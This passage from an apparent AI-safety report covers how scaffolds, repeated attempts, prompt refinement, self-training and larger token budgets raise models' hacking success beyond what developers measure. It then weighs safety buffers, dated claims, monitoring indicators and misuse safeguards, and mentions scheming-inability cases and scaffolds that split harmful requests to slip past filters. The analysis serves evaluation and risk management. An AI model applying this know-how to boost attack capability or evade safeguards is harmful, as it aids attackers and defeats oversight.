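The unmodified agent solved 58% of the test exercises on a single attempt. The best results within the budget were more than 40% higher in relative terms:

0.58 × 1.4 ≈ 0.81.

Prompt refinement did best. It needs only one extra call to the model after each failure, and it helped the agent search more efficiently than fresh attempts with the same instructions. A developer that reports the best of 12 attempts with the same instructions could therefore underestimate an attacker who also makes 12 attempts but refines the prompt after each failure.

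More attempts brought diminishing returns. If each attempt at every exercise had an independent 58% chance of success, two attempts would have solved about 82% of the exercises (1 − 0.42²). The actual success rate rose much more slowly, presumably because the model solved some exercises almost every time and others almost never. The agent also got stuck repeating the same command, which a better scaffold might prevent.

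The 40% figure compares many attempts with one, so a developer that already allows many attempts would see a smaller gain. The researchers also chose the best setting for each method using its results on the test exercises, which may slightly overstate the gain. With only 36 exercises, each one is worth almost 3 percentage points. On the other hand, the attacker had a tiny budget, and Wei and colleagues list web browsing, hand-written prompts and more advanced training among the improvements they didn't try.

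The exercises were also easy, so the result is better evidence of how quickly an agent can improve than of how close this model was to a dangerous level.

### Gains that need the model's weights

Only self-training changes the model. The researchers collected 33 successful attempts from the practice set and fine-tuned the model on them. After five passes, the model did better than the original on the test exercises, whether it had one attempt or several. After ten passes, it became more repetitive, so further attempts helped less.

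Self-training and the final test used 7.1 of the eight GPU-hours, leaving little for repeated attempts. Self-training might be a better choice with a larger budget, since the attacker trains the model once and can use it on many targets.

A customer of a hosted model can make the other four changes without access to its weights, unless the developer's safeguards stop them. On this evidence, keeping the weights private removes one way to improve the model but does little to reduce the buffer it needs. An open-weight model needs a buffer that also covers self-training by people who may have far more than $36 to spend.

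Attackers can't use repeated attempts or prompt refinement against targets that retain state from failed attempts. They can still give the agent more steps, but going beyond 40 didn't help. They can also use scaffold refinement and self-training, but both require practice exercises that resemble the target. A buffer based on the full 40% gain would probably be too large for such targets, at least on this budget.

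### Two weeks of work on a scaffold

AISI ran a cleaner test of scaffolding on a leading model, which it doesn't name. Its staff spent two weeks improving the system prompt, the command-line tool and the agent's design for long tasks. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, these changes raised the model's success rate on cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points over the previous best scaffold. Both scaffolds were limited to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

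The new scaffold also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that an unoptimised one needed. Someone with a fixed budget could therefore make more than seven attempts for every one they could make with the unoptimised scaffold.

It isn't clear how well the improvement would carry over to new tasks. AISI reports the gain on its "development set" but also says it developed the scaffold on a separate set of tasks. If it tuned the scaffold to the same tasks it used to measure the gain, the gain on new tasks could be smaller.

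Still, a competent government team had a reasonable scaffold and improved it by another 10 points in two weeks. Outsiders have much longer, though they probably wouldn't gain 10 points every two weeks, since the easiest improvements tend to come first.

### Larger token budgets

Giving a model more tokens can matter more than redesigning its scaffold. AISI and Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, each gave leading models far more tokens than usual on their private cyber tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of its tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt. An attempt at the higher limit cost about $10 on average.

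The success rate rose by roughly the same number of points each time the budget doubled. If each doubling adds s points, raising the budget from B₁ to B₂ adds

gain = s × log₂(B₂/B₁).

As an illustration, AISI suggests that a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. The token budget increases 25-fold, or about 4.6 doublings, so s would be about 5.4 points per doubling. A 20-point buffer would then cover 3.7 doublings, or a budget about 13 times the one in the developer's test.

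On the same figures, the buffer would also shrink by 5.4 points each time the price of tokens halved, even without a new scaffold, because an attacker could buy twice as many tokens for the same money.

These gains depend partly on scaffolding, because the models needed software that condensed the record of their earlier work to use so many tokens. AISI says it can't measure how much of the gain comes from the scaffold and how much from the model's ability to use it. Older models gained less from the same kind of scaffold, so a buffer based on last year's model could be too small for this year's.

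The effect is also large when measured by the length of task a model can complete. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that increasing the token budget twentyfold, from 2.5 million to 50 million, lengthened one recent model's time horizon on cyber tasks about sixfold, from about 40 minutes to about four hours, at an 80% chance of success.

Even the higher budgets may not show the limit of what the agents can do. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, all ten models that attempted AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. The testers told the models when they had succeeded but gave no hints about partial progress.

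### Keeping newer models out of the comparison

New models have improved quickly too, and it is easy to count their gains as gains from scaffolding. With its limit fixed at 2.5 million tokens, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the horizon of leading models was doubling every 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* At that pace, a sixfold increase would take

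4.7 × log₂6 ≈ 12 months.

The larger token budget improved one model's horizon by about as much as a year of new models would have at the old budget. Later models exceeded that trend, so new models may now achieve the same gain in less than a year.

The difference between the two kinds of gain is clearest on The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of an attack on a company network. It has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI later tested a newer version, which finished in six of ten.

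That doubling came from a change to the model, even though its name stayed the same, so a buffer for later scaffolds shouldn't have to cover it.

AISI found that no model could finish the simulation with fewer than 30 million tokens. At its usual limit of 2.5 million, AISI would have recorded no complete attacks, even by a model that could sometimes carry one out with a larger budget. The April version was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens, while the newer version levelled off before that.

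### A vendor's results with GPT-5

XBOW, which sells automated security testing, made the best-known claim that outsiders found more cyber ability in a model than its developer had reported. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it also published a system card, a report on the model's tests. OpenAI reported there that GPT-5's main reasoning version, which it presents as o3's successor, performed about as well as o3 on hacking exercises. That version couldn't complete any of OpenAI's simulated network attacks unaided, and OpenAI concluded that it was below the company's "High" threshold for cyber risk.

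A week or so later, de Moor and Ziegler (2025), in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance*, reported much stronger results.

| Tester | Test | Earlier models | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hacking exercises | o3 | Comparable to o3 |
| OpenAI | Simulated network attacks | o3 completed none unaided | Completed none unaided |
| XBOW (vendor's own figures) | Internal benchmark | 55%, using Claude Sonnet and Gemini together | 79% |

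XBOW also said that its agent broke into nearly twice as many real systems in the same time with GPT-5 as with the earlier models.

XBOW kept its scaffold and changed the model, so the 24-point difference doesn't show how much the scaffold added to GPT-5. XBOW also published no score for GPT-5 in a plain scaffold on the same benchmark. Its result does suggest that OpenAI's tests may have missed an improvement between models that appeared in a specialised scaffold. But the two companies used different tasks and compared GPT-5 with different models, which could explain some of the disagreement.

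XBOW has a commercial interest in showing that its platform brings out hidden abilities. Irregular, which tested GPT-5 with OpenAI, reached a more restrained conclusion in *Evaluating GPT-5's Cybersecurity Capabilities*, finding the model smarter than earlier ones but not a dependable tool for attacks. De Moor and Ziegler say they don't dispute OpenAI's assessment, and OpenAI had warned that better scaffolds could substantially raise the results. The case is a good reason to test models in specialised security scaffolds before release, but it doesn't establish that GPT-5 had crossed OpenAI's threshold.

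### The buffer these results would have required

The hypothetical model described earlier scored 38%, with the action line at 40% and the danger level at 60%. AISI's two weeks of scaffolding work would have raised its score to about 48%, well within the buffer. The gain of at least 23 points in the study by Wei and colleagues would have raised it to at least 61%, past the danger level.

But that study's gain could also apply as a ratio. Multiplying 38% by 1.4 gives only 53%, and an action line at

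60% ÷ 1.4 ≈ 43%

would be low enough. The two readings lead to different decisions about the same model, and a single experiment on one model can't show which is right. A cautious developer would use points here and set the line at 37% or lower. This matters most for models already near a threshold, like the Gemini models that set off Google's cyber alert.

For a buffer in effective compute, a rough conversion is available. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from a research institute concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, estimates that saving a factor of ten in training compute takes about 1.4 factors of ten in computing while the model runs. A 20-fold token budget would then be worth

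10^(log₁₀20 ÷ 1.4) ≈ 8.5

times the training compute, more than Anthropic's old sixfold buffer. MIRI found that the exchange rate varies between tasks and that extra tokens eventually stop helping, and its estimate isn't specific to hacking.

A developer can make this buffer much smaller by testing with a larger budget. At $10 an attempt, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550. Wei and colleagues recommend raising the number of attempts and steps until the score stops improving, and publishing evidence that it has. The buffer would then mainly cover new scaffolds, cheaper tokens and, for open-weight models, further training. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, the developer doesn't know how much further improvement to allow for.

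### What capture-the-flag exercises leave out

A buffer measured in exercise scores may not reflect how close an agent is to carrying out a real attack. Most exercises test a single skill, whereas an attack on a company may require dozens of steps across many machines. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) tested agents on more realistic networks and found that they struggled with long sequences of steps and that their results varied a lot between runs.

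Even AISI's network simulations are easier than many real targets. They start after the attacker has gained access to the network, have no active defenders, and don't penalize the model for setting off security alerts. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems, and said it couldn't tell how the model would do against well-defended ones. In *AgentCyberRange*, agents sometimes got past defences but left warning signs.

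Defenders will probably reduce the gains, especially those from repeated attempts, since each failure may alert them or close off a route. Real targets also give less reliable feedback than an exercise with a hidden flag. For one type of flaw, 18% of the reports from XBOW's earlier agent were false, although GPT-5 made no such errors in the same test.

Other omissions make exercises look too reassuring. The agents in these studies worked alone, while a real attacker can step in when an agent gets stuck, or use it only for the part it does well. An attacker who doesn't care which company to rob can also try thousands of weakly defended ones, so a low success rate on each may be enough. Blocking repeated attempts at one company does little to protect the rest.

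## Fixed buffers compared with dated claims and repeated testing

Scaffolding improvements eventually use up a fixed safety buffer. How long that takes depends mainly on the pace of improvement, which nobody has measured well for hacking or any other dangerous task. Some researchers therefore want developers to make safety claims that expire, or to keep checking their claims after release. Both approaches shorten the time a buffer has to cover, but developers still need a buffer, and neither approach helps much with open-weight models.

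### How long a buffer lasts

To size a fixed buffer, a developer needs a unit for measuring improvement on the dangerous task. It also needs to know how long it will take to run the next test and respond, and either how fast scaffolds will improve the released model or the most they can ever improve it. Developers control the testing schedule, but they have only rough estimates of the pace of improvement and no agreed unit. Effective compute doesn't work as a unit for many agent tasks, and points on a test are useful only if someone knows the score at which the model becomes dangerous.

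Suppose, purely for illustration, that a developer has found a good unit and that better scaffolds double a released model's effective capability every d months. A B-fold buffer then lasts

d × log₂(B) months.

A sixfold buffer like Anthropic's old one lasts about 7.8 months if d is 3 and 15.5 months if d is 6. Anthropic's old rules could also leave a gap of only 1.5-fold just before the next test was due. That gap would last 1.8 months if d is 3 and 3.5 months if d is 6.

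These doubling times are invented, but they are close to two rough estimates given earlier. Anthropic's informal estimate of threefold a year for all post-training enhancements means a doubling every 7.6 months, and the estimate of tenfold a year from Lifland and colleagues means one every 3.6 months. Neither estimate measures the gains to a single model after its release.

Increasing the buffer from sixfold to twelvefold adds only one doubling period, which is three months if d is 3. A wrong estimate of the pace has a larger effect. If scaffolds improve twice as fast as the developer expected, a buffer of any size lasts half as long.

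The developer can also turn the formula around. If it will take t months to run the next test and respond to the result, the buffer must be at least

2^(t/d).

The table assumes that the developer needs a month to respond after each test.

| Situation | Months to cover | Buffer if d = 3 | Buffer if d = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test every month | 2 | 1.6-fold | 1.3-fold |
| A test every three months | 4 | 2.5-fold | 1.6-fold |
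| A test every six months | 7 | 5-fold | 2.2-fold |
| A test once a year | 13 | 20-fold | 4.5-fold |
| An open-weight model in use for three years | 36 | 4,096-fold | 64-fold |

Frequent testing allows a much smaller buffer, but there is a limit to how often a developer can test. The EU Code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests, so a team that ran a full set every month would be testing continuously.

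### Sudden jumps and open-weight models

The formula assumes that scaffolds improve smoothly, but sometimes they improve abruptly. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test of whether models can exploit a common type of software flaw. GPT-4 Turbo first succeeded in 5% of cases. With a new scaffold from a project called Naptime, the same model succeeded in 71% of cases on a single attempt, and in all of them with several attempts.

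A 20-point buffer would have covered less than a third of that 66-point gain. The original testers could probably have achieved some of the gain by putting more work into their scaffold, but a developer relying on the 5% result could not have known how much it was missing.

A scaffold that quadruples effective capability overnight cuts a sixfold buffer to 1.5-fold, and a sixfold jump uses up the whole buffer, whatever the value of d. A developer could allow for jumps by making the buffer larger. If d is 6, steady progress doubles capability in six months, so a developer that also wants to allow for a fourfold jump needs an eightfold buffer. But it has little evidence to justify choosing fourfold. It also couldn't dismiss jumps as too rare to matter, because even a 5% chance of a jump in any given month means about a 26% chance of at least one within six months.

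Testing more often shortens the time before the developer notices a jump, though it doesn't prevent one. If a jump is equally likely at any moment, a developer that tests every six months will take three months on average to find it, and one that tests monthly will take about two weeks. If the model is hosted, the developer can then restrict access or add safeguards.

The developer of an open-weight model can't do this, so t has no limit and the required buffer keeps growing. A fixed buffer would stay sufficient only if the possible gain had a limit. If the developer could show that no scaffold would ever improve the model more than 50-fold, a 50-fold buffer would be enough for scaffolds, though users can also fine-tune the model. Nobody has established a useful limit for a current model. *Safety Cases* calls for a large margin even for GPT-2, which it considers unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

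### What a test can rule out

Barnett and Thiergart of MIRI argue that current testing methods cannot establish an upper limit on what a model can do, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out all of its abilities. They think this problem is more fundamental than the size of the buffer.

They also question the idea behind the buffer, that a model will show some weaker warning ability well before it becomes dangerous. The gap may be smaller than the developer expected, so that the model becomes dangerous before the next test. The warning ability and the dangerous one may also appear together if the same improvement causes both. In the earlier hypothetical example, a single scaffold took the model past the action line and the danger level at once.

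Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* is more optimistic. It defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper limit, but the limit applies only to a particular deployment. To find it, the developer replaces the people who might misuse the model with testers who are at least as dangerous. For example, a hundred full-time contractors probably outnumber all the lone terrorists who might use the model, and each contractor is probably more skilled. If the contractors can't get the model to do something dangerous, the terrorists probably can't either.

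This comparison fails if the deployment keeps changing. According to Redwood Research, a developer probably can't find testers to stand in for "the entirety of the ML research community", which will go on inventing scaffolds for years.

The two positions are closer than they look, because Barnett and Thiergart accept that a test could in principle assess misuse of an existing model, provided the testers are better than the attackers at finding dangerous uses. Testers can have advantages, such as a version of the model without safety training and permission to fine-tune it. They lose those advantages if someone publishes or steals the model's parameters, and they may never match a government's resources.

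A good team could therefore plausibly estimate an upper limit on what amateurs can do with a hosted model over the next few months, but not on what anybody will ever do with it. This is the best argument for putting a date on an inability claim, because testers have some chance of supporting a claim about the next three months.

### The case for a fixed number

A fixed number still has advantages over a judgement that the developer makes afresh each time. Outsiders can check it and tell when a company has quietly changed it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* says that regulators can enforce specific rules more consistently than safety cases, and that developers can usually show compliance with rules more cheaply. Reviewers of a safety case have to rely more on their own judgement, so a weak case might pass. They may also depend on the industry for much of their information.

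With a fixed buffer, the developer also commits to a rule before it knows the test result. Suppose a new model scores 45% in the running example. Under the fixed rule of acting at 40%, the developer must add stronger safeguards. If it can set the buffer by forecast instead, staff might argue that scaffolds will add only 10 points before the next test. That would bring the model to 55%, still below the danger level of 60%, so the developer could release it without the safeguards. The forecast might be honest and even correct, but the developer would have made it while customers were waiting and after learning which forecast would allow the release.

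*Safety Cases* recommends turning guidelines into hard standards wherever possible. Its example is an aviation rule that a navigation system must estimate an aircraft's position to within 10 nautical miles with a specified reliability. That rule works because engineers can measure the error directly, in a unit that doesn't change. A developer choosing a buffer has a much poorer measure, and the scaffolding it wants to allow for keeps changing.

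*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises this recommendation from a safety engineering perspective. It argues that hard standards are rigid, whereas engineers are supposed to revise a safety case from the start of a system's development until its retirement. *Safety cases for frontier AI* also warns that rules are slow to change, so developers may have to follow bad rules long after everyone knows they are bad. It suggests that regulators could use safety cases for the newest systems and write precise rules once they understand systems at that level.

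A developer could keep much of the benefit of a fixed number by treating it as a minimum. Staff could make the buffer larger if they expected fast progress, but they would need approval from someone outside the company to go below the minimum. The minimum might still be too small, but staff at least couldn't use a convenient forecast to lower it on their own.

### Forecasting and monitoring

To handle changes during a deployment, Redwood Research proposes forecasting improvements and monitoring them. The developer treats the deployment as a series of short periods in which nothing important changes. At the start of each period, its testers test the model with the best scaffolds and training methods then available. They repeat the tests as those methods improve, and the developer responds if the model has become dangerous.

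A major advantage of repeated testing is that when somebody publishes a better scaffold, the testers can download it as easily as a lone terrorist can. The developer doesn't have to guess in advance what people will invent. However, the method only works while the model stays on the developer's own servers.

Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers look for new scaffolds on the leaderboards for agent tests such as SWE-bench and Cybench, in software repositories and in new research papers. They admit that this gives an incomplete picture, partly because some people have good reasons to keep their improvements secret. For example, a criminal group with an unusually good hacking agent is unlikely to publish it.

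Their remedy is to set the capability thresholds conservatively, which reintroduces a buffer. Its size depends on how far the best secret scaffolds are ahead of the public ones. If they are six months ahead, a developer that tests every public scaffold the day it appears would still need a fourfold buffer at d = 3, or a twofold one at d = 6, and a larger one to allow time to respond.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* leaves open how to treat later enhancements, but it sketches how a developer might combine a buffer with monitoring. In this example, the developer allows for a year of expected gains from scaffolds and prompts, and for further training that uses more than 10% of the original training compute. It supports the allowance with a forecast based on past trends. The developer has to prepare a new safety case once later improvements have used up the buffer.

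This buffer adjusts to the pace of progress, since a year of gains is 16-fold at d = 3 and only fourfold at d = 6. But if the developer takes "expected" to mean its middle forecast, the real gain will exceed the buffer about half the time, even if the forecasts are good. A high forecast that only one outcome in twenty should exceed would be safer. But forecasters have little record to base such a figure on, and the high forecast for Cybench in 2025 was 16 points too low.

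Publishing the forecast would let outsiders judge it. Stelling and colleagues gave Google 25% for how it accounts for post-training enhancements, and said it could improve by explaining which enhancements it considers and how it forecasts that its buffer is wide enough. They also wanted Google to explain how enhancements affect different kinds of model, since reasoning models can often gain more from extra computing while they run.

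### Live indicators

Full tests take too long to run every month, but a developer could take a few quick measurements in between. Safety engineers call these safety performance indicators. Each one tracks a claim in the safety case and has a limit beyond which the claim is in doubt. For the hypothetical model, one indicator could be the best score anyone has reached with it on the original tasks. Suppose the safety case assumes that scaffolds will add no more than 10 points to the score of 38%. A score of 49% would show that the assumption had failed while the model was still 11 points below the danger level.

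*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) sets out what a company has to argue if it relies on indicators to keep a safety case valid throughout a product's life. The company has to make the indicators part of its normal safety management and have a way to check that they work. The paper proposes a second set of indicators for this check. An AI developer could, for instance, count how many important new scaffolds it found through its own monitoring and how many it heard about from journalists.

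Updating a safety case by hand would be slow. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* describes tools that would automatically add new test results to the case and keep a record linking each risk to the evidence about it. Outside reviewers would have their own tool for checking the case, and a shared registry would store the approved versions. A regulator could then see when and why a developer's claim had changed.

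Aviation has long used indicators of this kind. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) points out that they suggest which part of a safety argument has failed but leave unclear how much the risk has changed. A system can also keep performing well, without accidents, after part of its safety argument has become false. A new scaffold might make an AI model capable of a serious attack months before anyone attempts one, and the developer could easily mistake the absence of attacks for evidence that the old claim still held.

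One way to estimate the change in risk is to update the probability that the claim is true. Suppose a developer is 95% sure that no available scaffold makes its model dangerous. It has an indicator that raises an alarm in 80% of cases where such a scaffold exists, and in 10% of cases where none does. After an alarm, the probability that a dangerous scaffold exists is

(0.05 × 0.8) ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 30%.

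The developer should now be only 70% sure of its claim, which is probably not enough to keep the model available without stronger safeguards. To estimate the 80% and 10% figures, the developer would need a record of past alarms. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) lists this kind of updating as future work.

Indicators also depend on what people choose to measure and publish, which is a problem for dangerous tasks. Once a newer model is available, outsiders may stop testing the old one, so its best known score could stay at 38% because nobody has tried the latest scaffold on it.

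### Claims with an expiry date

An expiry date requires a developer to renew its claim even if no indicator has triggered an alarm. *Safety cases for frontier AI* says that a safety case should state any limit on how long it is valid, and gives two years as an example. That is far too long for an inability claim if scaffolds improve at close to the illustrative rates, because two years of progress would require a 16-fold buffer at d = 6 and a 256-fold buffer at d = 3.

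*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) uses a three-month period in its trial case. RobotCorp, a fictional company, wants an AI coding agent to write software for robots that work alongside people. It claims that the agent, including any updates over the next three months, has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm in that time. Any death, or any loss of more than $10 million, counts as unacceptable.

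The claim applies to an agent with a stated model version, scaffold and set of permissions. Because a test on the first day doesn't show that a better version will be safe a month later, Barrett and colleagues require a new evaluation whenever RobotCorp changes the model, scaffold or permissions. Until the agent passes, it can suggest code but can't add any to the product. The claim therefore lasts at most three months without renewal, and a new scaffold ends it sooner.

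Stating the scaffold also avoids a problem that reviewers found in a Google DeepMind safety case. The company had argued that its model was unable to scheme, meaning covertly pursue aims its developer didn't intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the case didn't make clear what system the company had tested, or what tools and accumulated context the model might have when deployed. Without that information, nobody could tell whether the claim covered a new scaffold.

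Unlike the developer of a public model, RobotCorp chooses its own scaffold, so it knows when the scaffold changes. Any customer of a public model can build a new scaffold without telling the developer. The developer can list the scaffolds it has tested, but its claim may be out of date the next day. RobotCorp has a similar problem with the model itself. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* notes that an outside supplier may make updates to a model that the user doesn't control.

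A claim that covers a short period can also make the risk look smaller than it is. If RobotCorp renews its claim every quarter, and the risk is just under 1 in 10,000 each time, the total for the year is close to 1 in 2,500. A developer that reports risk by the quarter should also report the yearly figure, or people may compare the quarterly figure with the yearly limits that other industries use.

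An expiry date matters only if something happens when the claim lapses. In the trial case, the agent automatically loses the right to add code. The developer of a hosted model could restrict it to trusted customers until it renews the claim, but this would cost money. *Safety Cases* recommends that regulators withdraw approval immediately if new evidence invalidates a safety case. Without such outside pressure, renewal could easily become what Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety", in which staff approve the same document every few months without much thought.

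Even a prompt response can't undo everything. If RobotCorp suspends its agent, the code that the agent has already written stays in the robots the company has sold. The trial case therefore includes an audit of those robots and, if necessary, a recall. When a claim about an open-weight model expires, people learn that the danger may have grown, but the expiry does nothing to reduce it.

The trial case is also unfinished, and RobotCorp would still have to gather much of the evidence. Barrett and colleagues use the case to decide whether further work on the safeguards would be worth the investment, and they do not claim that the agent is safe to deploy.

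### From inability to safeguards

In any later version of their case, Barrett and colleagues expect to drop the argument that the agent is unable to scheme. RobotCorp would then rely on physical limits on the robots and checks of the agent's code. Developers of leading models have been making a similar change as their models become more capable.

*Safety Cases* illustrates the difference between inability claims and claims about safeguards with a robber and a diamond. The diamond may be safe because the robber is an infant who can't walk (inability) or because the robber is in jail (safeguards). *Safety Cases* rates inability arguments as practical and potentially very strong, but expects them to fail for highly capable systems. An AI system that could automate half of all cognitive work could probably also do some of the dangerous things that developers test for.

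Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* quotes Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research predicting that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". Lawrence Chan of METR told the magazine that the field was "not at all" ready for what would replace them, since tests of safeguards were still crude and had no common standard.

The change had begun by 2025. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) notes that Anthropic had turned on its ASL-3 safeguards for its latest model and that OpenAI had described its models as close to its "High" threshold. The paper then shows how a developer might argue that safeguards make an otherwise dangerous assistant safe.

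1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that cover the main steps towards a disaster.
2. Testers try to get the assistant to answer them. The developer records how much time each tester spends and how many useful answers they get.
3. The developer estimates how many novices would be willing to spend that long, and how much the answers would help them. From this it works out how much risk the assistant adds.
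4. It keeps testing after release and forecasts the risk a month ahead. If the forecast is heading towards the limit, it repairs the safeguards or restricts access within a month.

The last step is a dated claim that the developer renews continuously. If the forecast is reliable and the developer can respond within a month, the risk should never reach the limit. Clymer and colleagues say the month is an arbitrary stand-in for the time a developer would need. They also require a worst-case estimate of the harm that could follow if the safeguards suddenly stopped working. Such an estimate is a better way to prepare for a jump than assuming smooth progress.

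Safeguards are also easier to repair than an inability claim. A developer can retrain a filter after someone finds a way around it, and the example assumes updates every 24 hours. But if someone finds a scaffold that makes a supposedly harmless model dangerous, the developer can't simply restore the inability, and has to either add the safeguards it had hoped to do without or withdraw the model.

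However, later scaffolds still matter, because the developer has to estimate the assistant's risk without safeguards before it can work out the risk with them, and a better scaffold can increase that first estimate. Suppose the safeguards remove 95% of the added risk. If a new scaffold triples the risk the assistant would add without safeguards, and the safeguards still remove 95% of it, the remaining risk also triples, from 5% of the original amount to 15%. A scaffold might also help people get past the safeguards, for instance by splitting a harmful project into requests that look harmless on their own. The developer therefore has to include new scaffolds in its tests of safeguards, as it did in its tests of ability.

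The example covers only novices with less than $30,000, so a case for skilled or well-funded attackers would need different evidence. Clymer and colleagues also leave out open-weight models. They mention that a developer could argue that such a model makes society resilient enough to offset the danger, but they don't develop the argument. Filters and account checks don't protect copies of an open-weight model, so its developer has to keep relying on inability unless it can make the resilience argument.
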